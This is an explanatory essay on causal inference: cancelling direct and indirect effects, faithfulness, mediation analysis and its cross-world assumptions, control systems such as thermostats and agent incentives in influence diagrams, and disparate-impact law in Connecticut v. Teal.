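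Philosophers commonly use two other pairs of terms for this distinction. In 2001, Hitchcock called the pill's overall effect its net effect and its effect along a single route a component effect, which one finds by holding fixed the variables on the other routes. In 2003, James Woodward distinguished total from contributing causes. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone changes Y or its probability. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X changes Y while other interventions hold fixed the variables not on this chain. In the invented population as a whole, the pill is a contributing cause of thrombosis by both routes but not a total cause.

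We can calculate a component effect for the pregnancy route only if the model has a variable on the other route. In Hesslow's example, the pill acts on clotting through a chemical in the blood. If we add this chemical to the model and hold it fixed, the component effect is −0.25 × 8 = −2. This equals the natural indirect effect because the model has no interactions. With an interaction, the component effect would depend on the level at which we held the chemical.

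Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, argues that questions like "Does the pill cause thrombosis?" often have no single answer, because there are many causal relations and no reason to reserve the word "cause" for one of them. He points out that the index of Pearl's book on causality has entries for total effects, direct effects, contributing causes and much else, but no definition of causation. This seems the right attitude to the pill, because once we know that the effects are +2, −2 and 0, deciding whether to call the pill a cause of thrombosis would add nothing to what we know about the case.

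### Faithfulness

A causal graph with missing arrows implies that some variables are statistically independent, either outright or conditional on other variables. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. The pill example violates faithfulness because clots are equally common among women who take the pill and women who don't, even though all three arrows are present and the graph therefore implies no independence.

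This cancellation can mislead programs that infer causal graphs from data. A typical program starts by connecting every pair of variables and removes a connection whenever the two variables test as independent. Given the pill data, it would remove the connection between pill and thrombosis. But among women with the same pregnancy status, the two are dependent, because the pill adds 2 to the risk in each group. Under faithfulness, the only arrangement of the remaining arrows that produces this pattern is pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis, so the program would output a graph in which blood clots cause pregnancy.

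The usual defence of assuming that paths don't cancel is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. If a is the pill's direct effect, b the effect of pregnancy and d the fall in the pregnancy rate, the paths cancel only if a = b × d. The combinations that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so if the three numbers came from any smooth distribution, the probability that they satisfied the equation would be zero. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved the corresponding result for linear models with any number of variables, and Christopher Meek extended it to discrete variables in 1995. The argument assumes that nothing adjusts one path to offset the other, as a thermostat adjusts heating to offset cold weather.

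Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) add in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main causal frameworks, that the result depends on which set of distributions one draws from. Among all distributions of three binary variables in which the first is independent of each of the other two, nearly all fit no graph faithfully, because the first variable still depends on the other two taken together. One example is the coin circuit with a fair coin, where the switch is independent of the coin and of the output, but anyone who knows both can work out the switch's position.

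Near-cancellation is a more practical difficulty, because it isn't rare and in a finite sample it looks the same as exact cancellation. Suppose that 29 per cent of women without the pill become pregnant, instead of 30. The total effect is then 0.08 per 1,000, and faithfulness holds, but a trial would need about 4.2 million women in each arm for a difference of this size to reach twice its standard error. Detecting the direct effect would take only 4,000 women in each group, because among women who don't become pregnant the risks are 3 per 1,000 with the pill and 1 per 1,000 without it.

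If a direct and an indirect effect each fall at random between −1 and 1, the probability that they cancel exactly is zero, but the probability that their sum lies within 0.1 of zero is almost 10 per cent. With ten such pairs of paths, the chance of at least one near-cancellation is about 64 per cent. Statisticians therefore also study a stronger assumption, under which every connected pair of variables must depend on each other by more than some minimum amount. Wang and colleagues report that the distributions that violate this stronger assumption can take up a substantial part of the whole space.

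### Why total effects no longer come first

For decades many psychologists followed a procedure that missed such cases. In 1986 Reuben Baron and David Kenny proposed a series of regressions for testing whether a variable mediates an effect. The researcher first had to show that the cause affects the outcome, and only then added the mediator to the regression to see whether the coefficient of the cause shrank.

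For the pill, the first regression gives a coefficient of 0, and a researcher who followed the rule would stop there. Adding pregnancy to the regression would give coefficients of 2 for the pill and 8 for pregnancy. Pearl describes two traditional ways of calculating the indirect effect. One is to subtract the pill's second coefficient from its first, which gives 0 − 2 = −2. The other is to multiply the pill's effect on pregnancy by pregnancy's effect on the outcome, which gives −0.25 × 8 = −2. The regressions are therefore sound in this example, and the only mistake is the rule's requirement to stop after the first one.

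Methodologists dropped that requirement, and Kenny came to regard it as unnecessary, because direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs, as they do here, and because tests of the total effect can have low statistical power even when all of the effect runs through the mediator. Suppose that the cause shifts the mediator by 0.14 standard deviations, and the mediator shifts the outcome by the same fraction. The total effect is then 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.02. A researcher needs about 400 observations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting either link, but more than 20,000 to have the same chance of detecting the total effect. Under the old rule, she would usually give up on a mediated effect for which she had good evidence.

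The "proportion mediated", the indirect effect divided by the total effect, is a poor summary when paths oppose each other. For the pill, it is undefined because the indirect effect is −2 and the total effect is 0.

### The mediation formula

Subtracting or multiplying coefficients works only if the effect of one variable doesn't depend on the level of another. In his 2001 paper Pearl gave a formula that doesn't need this condition. The quantity that no ordinary trial provides is the mean of Y(1, M(0)), the risk with the pill but with the pregnancies that would have occurred without it. Under the assumptions below, it is

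E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y | X = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | X = 0)

The formula takes the observed risks among women on the pill and weights them by how common each pregnancy status is among women not on it. In the invented data, women on the pill have a risk of 3 per 1,000 if they don't become pregnant and 11 if they do:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 11 = 5.4

Subtracting 3.4, the risk without the pill, gives the natural direct effect of 2. Exchanging the roles of the two groups in the formula gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4, and subtracting 3.4 from this gives the indirect effect of −2.

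In real data the two groups of women will also differ in age, health and so on. The researcher then applies the formula separately to women who are alike in these respects and averages the results. When there are too many combinations for that, she can use regressions, as *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects*, an online teaching chapter, demonstrates:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the treatment, the mediator and the background variables.
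2. For each person, predict the outcome with and without the treatment, leaving the mediator at its observed value, and take the difference.
3. Fit a second model that predicts this difference from the treatment and the background variables.
4. Use the second model to predict everyone's difference as if nobody had received the treatment, and average the predictions.

In the chapter's simulation of a million people, the true natural direct effect is 1 and this procedure gives 0.994.

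### What the formula assumes about confounding

Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, list four conditions for interpreting the results as natural effects. For the pill they are:

1. No unrecorded factor influences both pill use and thrombosis. Doctors who avoid prescribing the pill to women with a history of clots would violate this.
2. No unrecorded factor influences both pregnancy and thrombosis. A woman's age might do so.
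3. No unrecorded factor influences both pill use and pregnancy. A strong wish not to have a child might, if it makes women take the pill and also be careful in other ways.
4. No consequence of pill use influences both pregnancy and thrombosis.

*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a scoping review, notes that a total effect needs only the first condition. A controlled direct effect needs the first two. Randomising the pill ensures that the first and third conditions hold, but not the second, because the experimenter doesn't choose who becomes pregnant.

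Suppose, for example, that half the women have an unrecorded trait that adds 4 per 1,000 to their risk of clots and also makes pregnancy more likely. Without the pill, 50 per cent of the women with the trait and 10 per cent of the others become pregnant; with the pill, 10 per cent and none do. The average pregnancy rates are still 30 and 5 per cent, and the true direct and indirect effects are still +2 and −2. But every woman who becomes pregnant on the pill has the trait, so pregnancy on the pill looks more dangerous than it is. The mediation formula therefore gives a direct effect of about 2.5 instead of 2, even in a perfectly randomised trial.

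Pearl explains that, in general, including the mediator in a regression only compares people who happen to have the same value of the mediator, and doesn't disable the path through it. These people may differ in other ways because they reached that value for different reasons.

Violations of the fourth condition are common too. In a trial, some women assigned to the pill don't take it as directed. Whether a woman takes it affects both her chance of pregnancy and her blood, so adherence is a consequence of the assignment that influences both mediator and outcome. *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* shows that recording adherence isn't enough to calculate the natural effects in general, but it is enough if nobody does the opposite of what the assignment encourages.

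Applied researchers have begun to deal with this openly. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, published in 2026, examines how much of the benefit of bystander resuscitation comes from restarting the patient's circulation before arrival at hospital. Ambulance crews record the patient's initial heart rhythm, an obvious variable to adjust for, after compressions have begun, so the compressions may have changed it. The study therefore presents its rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound, not as corrected estimates.

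The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Pearl shows, for instance, that researchers can sometimes use different background variables for different pairs, and that some effects can be calculated even when treatment assignment is confounded. He would rather have researchers draw the causal graph and let an algorithm check it than judge independence conditions one by one.

### The cross-world assumption

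Even if all four conditions hold for every variable that an experimenter could manipulate, the formula needs one more assumption. A woman's pregnancy status without the pill must be independent of her risk of clots with the pill, at each pregnancy status:

M(0) independent of Y(1, m), for every m

Like the nested counterfactual, this assumption is cross-world, so nobody can check it by observing both quantities in the same woman. The fourth condition implies this assumption in Pearl's models, but only because Pearl also assumes that the background factors of different variables are independent of each other. Many papers nonetheless treat the assumption and the fourth condition as the same thing.

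The assumption can fail undetectably. Suppose, for example, that half the women have a different unrecorded trait. Without the pill, 50 per cent of women with the trait and 10 per cent of the others become pregnant, but the trait doesn't affect their risk of clots. With the pill, 5 per cent of both groups become pregnant, but a pregnancy now raises the risk by 14 per 1,000 for women with the trait and by 2 per 1,000 for the others.

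A trial of the pill would produce exactly the same data as before. The average risks are 1 and 9 without the pill and 3 and 11 with it, and the pregnancy rates are 30 and 5 per cent. An experimenter who could also assign pregnancies at random (no ethics committee would allow it) would find the same four risks again. But the risk with the pill and the pregnancies that would have occurred without it is now

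½ × (3 + 0.50 × 14) + ½ × (3 + 0.10 × 2) = 6.6

The natural direct effect is 6.6 − 3.4 = 3.2, but the formula gives 2. The women who would have become pregnant without the pill are mostly those for whom pregnancy on the pill is especially dangerous. An experimenter can't identify these women, because in women who take the pill, pregnancy no longer depends on the trait.

Robins and Richardson use a similar example to state the objection to natural effects. A researcher who adopts Pearl's assumptions can calculate a wrong direct effect from her data and never find out, because no intervention on the variables in her graph could reveal the error. People who think scientific claims must be refutable, and whose slogan is "no causation without manipulation", do not consider such a theory scientific.

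Wang and colleagues, including Robins and Richardson, count the assumptions in Pearl's models. For three binary variables with the same arrows as in the pill example, each unit has seven potential values: one for the first variable, two for the second and four for the third. Describing their distribution in a population takes 2⁷ − 1 = 127 numbers. The usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding for a single total effect reduces this to 123. Pearl's assumption of independent background factors reduces it to 19, because the three groups of potential values can then be described separately, with 1, 3 and 15 numbers. A researcher needs none of these 104 further restrictions for the total effect, and most of them concern situations that cannot occur together.

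We can calculate limits for the natural direct effect without any cross-world assumption. Robins and Richardson say that these limits can be quite informative, but for the pill they don't even determine whether the effect is positive or negative. The risk in the mixed case could be anything from 0, if no woman would get a clot in her particular combination, to 3 + 11 = 14, so the natural direct effect could be anything from −3.4 to +10.6.

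### Pearl's defence

Pearl accepts that the assumptions are untestable, but replies that they are meaningful and not very different from the assumptions of no common causes that researchers make all the time. In the last example, the trait influences both pregnancy and thrombosis, so it belongs in the graph. A researcher who knew of it would record it, apply the formula separately to women with and without it, and get the correct answer of 3.2. She has to judge whether she has left out a common cause, which is a familiar problem.

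This is a good answer, but it leaves a difference in how researchers discover their mistakes. Randomising pregnancy as well as the pill would reveal the trait in the earlier example, which added 4 per 1,000 to the risk of clots, but not the trait in the second example.

Robins and Richardson list weaknesses in the demand for testability itself. Many experiments that are possible in principle are unethical or impractical. When researchers do run an experiment, they usually have to assume that the participants resemble the population of interest. In every experiment, they must also assume, without being able to test it, that the intervention changes only what it is supposed to.

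Naimi and colleagues also argue that natural effects can't guide policy. Women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often, have more mammograms and so receive more diagnoses of breast cancer. A natural indirect effect would measure how much of the increase is due to the extra screening. But a health service can't give untreated women the mammograms that each would have had under treatment, because it doesn't know which ones those are. Their conclusion goes too far, because the coil in the pill example comes close to producing the natural indirect effect without anyone having to know which women it protects.

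### Effects that an experiment could measure

Naimi and colleagues prefer controlled direct effects, which correspond to a possible policy and can be measured by an experiment that sets both treatment and mediator. For the pill, the controlled direct effect is 2 at either pregnancy status, and it remains correct in the example with the undetectable trait. But it doesn't measure how much the pill helps by preventing pregnancy, so researchers can't use it to divide the total effect into parts.

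Interventional effects keep the division into two parts but replace each person's own mediator with a random draw. An experimenter would give every woman the pill and then decide by lottery who becomes pregnant, each with a 30 per cent chance. The risk would be 0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 11 = 5.4, and the interventional direct effect would be 2. This holds even in the example with the undetectable trait, because the lottery does not depend on the trait. When background variables are available, the draw comes from women who are alike in those variables. Interventional effects need no cross-world assumption, and researchers can handle problems like adherence if they record the variable in question.

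However, interventional effects may not describe anything that happens to an actual person. According to *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects*, an interventional indirect effect can exist even if the mediator relays no effect in anybody. Suppose that in half of a population the treatment switches the mediator on, but the mediator doesn't affect the outcome. In the other half, the mediator would raise the outcome by 1, but the treatment doesn't affect the mediator, which stays off. There is no direct path, so the treatment doesn't change anyone's outcome. But in the lottery, the mediator is on for half of the people under treatment and for nobody without it. Switching it on raises the outcome by 0.5 on average across the population, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The interventional total effect is also 0.25, although the ordinary total effect is zero.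 This is a serious drawback for someone looking for hidden paths behind a total effect of zero.

Separable effects come from Robins and Richardson's attempt to settle the dispute. Pearl had defended natural direct effects with a case in which an ordinary experiment would measure one. Robins and Richardson work it out for smoking, high blood pressure and heart attacks. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. Then a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would measure the direct effect of smoking, which seems to contradict the claim that no experiment can measure a natural direct effect. Robins and Richardson show that the case implicitly adds two variables to the graph, nicotine and the other substances, which have so far always occurred together. The natural direct effect is an ordinary effect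 of the other substances, and researchers can calculate it with the mediation formula before anyone has made a nicotine-free cigarette.

The pill would be split into a component that prevents pregnancy and one that promotes clotting. A tablet with only the clotting component would produce a risk of 5.4, and one with only the contraceptive component a risk of 1.4. The cross-world assumption then becomes a prediction about a product that doesn't exist yet, which a trial could test if the product were made. In the example with the undetectable trait, a trial of the clotting component alone would find a risk of 6.6, which would expose the error.

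This approach is less general because it only works if such a split makes sense. Pills without oestrogen come close to one, because doctors regard oestrogen as the main source of the clotting risk. But the risk also varies between generations of combined pills, which suggests that the division isn't clean. Robins and Richardson discuss a variant of Pearl's case in which the intervention needed is more controversial, and they see this as a benefit because it forces researchers to say what they would change. Naimi and colleagues object that the result is no longer a natural effect but a controlled direct effect in a larger graph. They are right, but it's hard to see why that would bother anyone who wants an effect that experiments can check. *Longitudinal mediation analysis with multilevel and latent growth models* extends separable effects to studies with repeated measurements.

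*Mediated probabilities of causation* studies the probability that an exposure caused a given person's outcome through a mediator. Its method, though recent, still needs a cross-world assumption, which the paper describes as unenforceable even in a randomised experiment. It also assumes that the exposure never prevents the mediator, and that among exposed people the mediator never prevents the outcome. The pill violates the first of these two assumptions because it prevents pregnancy. If we relabel the mediator as "not pregnant", the pill violates the second, because not being pregnant prevents clots. The method therefore can't be used where two paths oppose each other.

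## The thermostat: a controller that removes a total effect

The pill's two effects on thrombosis cancel only by coincidence, but a thermostat is designed to make the weather's effects on room temperature cancel. Cold weather lowers the temperature directly, through the walls and windows, and raises it indirectly, by making the thermostat turn up the heater. A good thermostat runs the heater just enough to replace the heat the room loses, so the weather has a direct effect on the room temperature but no total effect. Removing the insulation increases the direct effect, but the heating increases to match, as long as the heater is powerful enough.

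The economist Milton Friedman described the same arrangement in central banking in *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003). He compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. The weather is mainly the velocity of money, which is how often a dollar changes hands in a year. Velocity climbed to nearly 20 per cent above its trend by 1997 and was back on trend by 2003. The Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2 per cent a year while velocity rose and raised it to 7.5 per cent while it fell, and inflation stayed fairly low and stable throughout.

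Friedman meant this as praise for the Federal Reserve. Other economists have since drawn a statistical lesson from it. Anyone who compared only money growth and inflation would see the first more than double while the second hardly moved, and might conclude that money has no effect on prices. But the same figures are also consistent with money having no effect. Velocity is total spending divided by the quantity of money, so it falls if the central bank creates more money and spending doesn't respond. The evidence for a thermostat therefore has to come from elsewhere, and Friedman points to the earlier decades, when money growth fluctuated widely and prices were unstable.

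### Kennaway's simulations

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems in general violate faithfulness, and that they do so robustly. A control system in this sense uses energy to keep some measurable quantity near a set value despite other influences. The simplest simulated example has two equations, which we can read as describing a heated room:

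rate of change of O = k × (R − P)

P = O + D

P is the room temperature, R the thermostat's setting, O the heater's contribution and D the contribution of everything else, including the weather. The heater's output rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm. Kennaway fixed R at 0 and let D drift randomly on a timescale of about a second. The controller, with k = 100, reacted in about a hundredth of a second. (A real house is far slower, but the controller just has to be much faster than the weather.) Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were as follows.

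| | Room temperature | Outside influences |
|---|---|---|
| Heater output | 0.002 | −0.999 |
| Room temperature | | 0.043 |

The heater and the outside influences both directly affect the room's temperature, but neither is noticeably correlated with it. They are almost perfectly correlated with each other, even though they have no direct connection. A program that assumed faithfulness would therefore connect the heater to the outside influences and leave the room's temperature unconnected.

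The two small correlations have different explanations. Because R is 0, the room temperature is proportional to the rate of change of the heater's output, and Kennaway proves that a quantity that ends where it began has zero correlation with its rate of change. The product of the two is the rate of change of half the quantity's square, so it sums to zero over the period. This holds for any value of k, so even a poor thermostat of this type would hide the heater's effect.

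The weather's effect is less completely hidden than the heater's. If P = O + D and P is uncorrelated with O, then the correlation between P and D equals the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In the simulation, D's standard deviation was 23.2 times P's, which gives a correlation of 0.043. Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, but this one would persist in a longer run, and only a better controller would reduce it. The claim of robustness is therefore exact for the heater and a good approximation for the weather.

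A feedback controller cannot avoid this small remainder. A thermostat that senses only the room's temperature can't react to cold weather until the room has cooled slightly. But in a steady cold spell, the temperature returns fully to the setting, because the heater's output keeps changing until it does. Kennaway contrasts this with a ball in a bowl, which also resists a push but stays displaced, in proportion to the force, for as long as the push lasts.

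### A thermostat as a decision problem

In the copy circuit, a relay copies a switch and an exclusive-or gate compares the two. The switch has no total effect on the gate's output because somebody wired the circuit that way. A thermostat can arrive at the same circuit by pursuing a goal. To show this, we need a model that includes a goal, such as the influence diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). *Agent Incentives* takes these diagrams, which analysts had long used to help people make better decisions, and uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do once training has optimised it for some objective.

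A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Ordinary nodes work as before. Decision nodes represent an agent's choices, and the arrows into a decision show what the agent observes when it chooses. Utility nodes are numbers whose sum the agent maximises, and no arrows leave them. Every node except the decisions has an equation. A policy is a rule, possibly with a random element, for making decisions based on observations. Adding a policy to the diagram gives an ordinary structural causal model. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected utility, and there may be more than one.

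For the thermostat, let X be a fair coin that shows 1 on cold days and 0 on mild ones. The decision D is 1 if the heater is on. The room is off target, T = 1, if the heater is off on a cold day or on on a mild one:

T = X XOR D

U = 1 − T

The agent observes X, so the arrows are X → D, X → T, D → T and T → U. It observes the weather rather than the room because the graph may not contain loops. A model with feedback would need separate nodes for the room temperature at successive moments. The drawback of this simplification, as Kennaway points out, is that a controller that works out its response from the disturbances it senses does not counteract any others, so a roomful of guests would overheat this agent's house.

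There are four policies without a random element.

| Policy | Expected utility | Total effect of X on T |
|---|---|---|
| Never heat | 1/2 | +1 |
| Always heat | 1/2 | −1 |
| Heat on cold days only (D = X) | 1 | 0 |
| Heat on mild days only (D = 1 − X) | 0 | 0 |

A random policy mixes these and can't reach 1, so D = X is the only optimal policy. Putting it into the equation for T gives X XOR X, which is the copy circuit with the heater as the relay. If an installer wired the heater backwards, so that D = 1 switched it off, the optimal policy would be D = 1 − X and the total effect would again be zero.

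The last row shows that a total effect of zero does not mean the thermostat works. A thermostat that heats only in mild weather keeps the room off target every day, so the weather still has no total effect on whether the room is on target.

The thermostat resembles either the pill or the copy circuit, depending on which outcome we look at. Suppose (with invented figures) that the room temperature in degrees is 20 − 6X + 6D. Under D = X, the weather's natural direct effect on temperature is −6 degrees and its natural indirect effect is +6 degrees, with no interaction, as with the pill. If the outcome is instead whether the room is off target, the weather's effects match those in the copy circuit, because a cold day without heating and a mild day with heating leave the room equally far off target.

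### Why every optimal policy responds to the weather

If the agent can't see the weather, it has to heat with the same probability q on cold and mild days. Its expected utility is then ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. Removing the arrow from X to D lowers the best attainable expected utility from 1 to ½. An observation is called material if removing it lowers this utility. Carey gives a simpler version of the calculation, in which a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a coin has landed, and seeing the coin first raises the expected payoff by 0.5.

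The weather is most informative when a fair coin determines it. If only one day in ten is cold, an agent that never heats already gets 0.9, so seeing the weather adds only 0.1. The weather is still material, and D = X is still the only optimal policy.

Materiality applies only to what the agent observes directly, so Everitt and colleagues introduce a broader concept, the response incentive, which also covers causes further back. A policy responds to a variable if some intervention on that variable would change the decision in at least one possible state of the background factors. There is a response incentive on the variable if every optimal policy responds to it. Suppose the agent reads an outdoor sensor that always shows the weather correctly. The agent would gain nothing by also observing the weather itself, but there is still a response incentive on the weather, because changing it would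 change the reading and so the heating. The same reasoning applies when a variable such as race or gender affects a decision through an applicant's record.

In the thermostat model, this response is the reason why the total effect disappears. Write D(1) and D(0) for the heater's setting on a given day if the weather were cold or mild. Then

T(1) − T(0) = [1 − D(1)] − D(0)

If the heater ignores the weather, D(1) and D(0) are equal and the total effect on that day is +1 or −1. If it responds, one of them is 1 and the other 0, and the total effect is zero. An agent that ignored the weather and tossed a fair coin to decide whether to heat would bring the average effect to zero, as in the coin circuit, but the weather would still have an effect every day.

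Often the graph alone is enough to rule out a response incentive. The criterion has two steps:

1. Delete the arrow from any observation that could tell the agent nothing more about the utility it can affect, given its decision and its other observations.
2. Look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. If none is left, there can be no response incentive.

The first step is to check every path between the observation and those utility nodes. A path carries no information if it passes through something already known, namely the decision or another observation. The exception is a node that two arrows on the path both point into, which blocks the path unless the agent knows that node or one of its effects. Suppose the agent sees the weather and hears a radio report about it. The report is connected to the room only through the weather, which the agent already knows, so this step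 removes the arrow from the report to the decision. The arrow from the weather stays because the weather affects the room directly. If the agent had only the radio, the report's arrow would stay, and both the report and the weather could have response incentives.

The proof that the criterion never wrongly rules out an incentive is constructive. It starts with any optimal policy that uses a useless observation, and has the agent always act as if that observation had one fixed value. The expected utility doesn't change, so the new policy is also optimal, and it ignores the observation. If every path from a variable to the decision runs through such observations, at least one optimal policy doesn't respond to that variable.

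Everitt and colleagues also show that the criterion can't be improved using the graph alone, because wherever a path remains, some choice of equations produces a response incentive, though others may not. Suppose heating now also lowers U by c, so that U = 1 − T − cD, which adds an arrow from D to U. With c = 0.3 (again invented), heating on a cold day gives 0.7 and not heating gives 0, so the agent still responds. With c = 1.2, the graph is the same but the agent never heats, so there is no response incentive and the weather's total effect on T is 1.

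In the cheaper case, the room is on target in all weather, but the agent's utility is 1 on mild days and 0.7 on cold ones. Cold weather therefore has no total effect on the room's temperature, but it has a total effect of −0.3 on utility, through the fuel bill.

### Unreliable sensors

Go back to free heating and suppose the agent sees only an outdoor sensor, which is wrong on a share e₁ of cold days and a share e₀ of mild days. If the heater follows the sensor, the room is off target exactly when the sensor is wrong, so

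TE = e₁ − e₀

If the sensor is wrong on 10 per cent of both cold and mild days, the total effect is still zero. If it is wrong on 15 per cent of cold days and 5 per cent of mild ones, the total effect is 0.10. If cold and mild days are equally likely, the room is off target on 10 per cent of days in both cases, so the total effect doesn't measure how well the thermostat works.

With equal error rates, the total effect is zero on each individual day if a fault reverses the reading whatever the weather, as with the unreliable relay in the copy circuit. If errors in cold and mild weather instead have separate, independent causes, the effect is zero only on average. On 9 per cent of days the room would be off target only in cold weather, on another 9 per cent only in mild weather, and these opposite effects cancel.

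If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time in both kinds of weather, following it is optimal only when between 10 and 90 per cent of days are cold. If only 5 per cent are cold, then out of 1,000 days the sensor shows "cold" correctly on 45 and wrongly on 95, so the agent does better to ignore it and never heat. The room is then off target on 5 per cent of days instead of 10, and the total effect of the weather rises from 0 to 1. An optimal controller removes a total effect only when doing so increases its utility, and here its utility is higher if it leaves the effect in place.

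### Inferring causes from a regulated system

If heating is free and the sensor makes no errors, a statistician with perfect records from the thermostat would face the same problem as with the copy circuit, because the records include no cold day with the heater off. Sensor errors would produce such days.

In Kennaway's simulations, the data are faithful to some causal graph, but never the true one, so tests for violations of faithfulness don't detect the problem. Other researchers have extended causal inference to systems with feedback, but every extension Kennaway examined relies on assumptions that exclude control systems. For one method, the recommendation is to take measurements far enough apart for temporary disturbances to settle, which discards the only data that could reveal how the heater and the room are related.

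Measuring more variables helps less than one might expect. If the statistician could record every outside influence, the heater's output plus those influences would equal the room temperature exactly. When Kennaway left a tenth of the variance in the outside influences unrecorded, the correlation between the room temperature and the sum of the heater's output and the recorded influences fell from 1 to 0.13. It fell so far because the unrecorded part still varied about seven times as much as the room temperature.

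Moving the thermostat's dial is more informative. When Kennaway varied the setting at random, independently of the outside influences, the correlation between heating and room temperature rose to 0.72, but a correlation doesn't give the size of the effect. In the model, one extra unit of heating raises the room temperature by one unit. A regression of temperature on heating would give about half a unit, because much of the heating only makes up for cold weather. Dividing the dial's effect on room temperature by its effect on heating gives the correct answer of 1. Statisticians call a variable used in this way an instrument. To measure the direct effect of the weather, someone would have to fix the heater at one level and wait for the weather to change.

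Intervening on the room temperature is harder than the notation do(P = p) suggests. If an experimenter brings in a fan heater, it either overpowers the thermostat, which drives the system into a state it is never normally in, or becomes another disturbance that the thermostat cancels. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed next to the thermostat makes the furnace burn less, so the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who noticed that the furnace burned less whenever the candle was lit might mistakenly look for a candle detector in the furnace.

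The same behaviour can reveal a controller. In the Test for the Controlled Variable, the experimenter disturbs something that ought to affect a quantity and checks whether the quantity changes. If it doesn't, despite a clear physical route from the disturbance to the quantity, a controller is probably at work, and anything that changes to oppose the disturbance may be its output. The disturbance has to be mild and slow enough for the controller to counteract.

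The test requires knowing the physical route beforehand. Houses lose heat in winter, so a constant indoor temperature is evidence of a heater. The route from money to prices is disputed, and observing stable inflation can't resolve that dispute. Kennaway's results come from equations and simulations, and the paper leaves open how much control systems distort causal analyses of real data, such as measurements of gene activity or brain scans.

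## Admissions and promotion: discrimination measured in total or by path

An employer whose test disadvantages one group can compensate by favouring that group at a later stage. But unlike a thermostat, which heats the same room that the weather cools, the employer helps different people from those the test harmed. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether such compensation excuses the test.

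Four Black employees of Connecticut's welfare department had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the post they first had to pass a written test, and they sued after failing it. Of the white candidates, 206 of 259 passed (79.5 per cent), compared with 26 of 48 Black candidates (54.2 per cent). Black candidates scored 6.7 points lower on average, and the state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the gap in pass rates.

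More than a year later, and about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of those who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, though the state disputed that description. Eleven of those promoted were Black and 35 were white, which amounted to 22.9 per cent of all Black candidates and 13.5 per cent of all white candidates. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

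Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read it to cover disparate impact, so a practice that disproportionately excludes one group can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, unless the employer shows that it is related to the job. In *Teal* the Court rejected the bottom-line defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects "any individual", and that an employer can't justify discriminating against some members of a group by treating other members well. The state could still win by showing that the test measured skills a supervisor needs.

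### The two stages in numbers

Race can affect promotion in this process by two paths, the test and the later selection. Among those who passed, the state promoted 42.3 per cent of the Black candidates (11 of 26) and 17.0 per cent of the white ones (35 of 206). Combining each group's pass rate with each group's selection rate gives a two-by-two square like the one in the drug example.

| | Pass rate of white candidates | Pass rate of Black candidates |
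|---|---|---|
| Selection rate of white candidates who passed | 13.5% | 9.2% |
| Selection rate of Black candidates who passed | 33.7% | 22.9% |

Starting from the white candidates' figures, the lower pass rate alone subtracts 4.3 percentage points and the higher selection rate alone adds 20.1. The interaction is −6.4 points, because a higher selection rate adds less when fewer candidates pass. The three add up to the overall difference of 9.4 points.

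These differences between stages equal causal effects only under strong assumptions. The number of posts was limited, so if more Black candidates had passed, the state might not have promoted more of them. The stages also overlapped, because the state listed those who passed in order of rank, as a lawyer explained at oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court. Part of any measured gap may also not be an effect of race. If candidates of one race happened to be older, for example, and older people did worse on written tests, age would contribute to the gap without being a consequence of race. Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim, who have developed methods for analysing such disparities, therefore divide an observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts.

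The later selection could not help anyone who had failed the test. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 38 of them would have gone on to the next stage instead of 26. The state's favorable treatment at that stage helped the 26 but not the other 12. The bottom-line advantage is therefore an average over people whom the process affected in opposite directions. The same kind of averaging conceals the effect in the coin circuit.

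Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the plaintiffs had proved discrimination with group figures for the test but denied the state the right to reply with group figures for the whole process. He has a point about the evidence, since about ten of the 22 Black candidates who failed would have failed even at the white rate, and no group figure can show whether a particular plaintiff was one of them. But the bottom line is no better evidence on that question, because it describes what happened to other people. The majority's reading focuses on the stage at which the four plaintiffs lost their chance.

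The majority also relied on *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), in which a company refused to hire women with preschool-age children. Women made up 75 to 80 per cent of those hired for the job, but the Court still held that the rule was unlawful unless the company could justify it as a genuine requirement of the job.

### The legal question and the causal one

In *Teal*, the majority looked at one stage and the dissenters at the total, but neither asked about the effect of race as a causal model defines it. That effect is the difference between a candidate's result and the result the same person would have had as a member of another race. A disparate-impact claim concerns the effect of a practice, so the relevant intervention is to drop or replace the test, which an employer can do, whereas nobody can assign a candidate's race.

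A causal path can also be real and lawful. If the test had measured what supervisors need to know, the state could have kept it despite the same gap in pass rates. Judging whether a requirement is sufficiently related to a job takes more than a causal graph.

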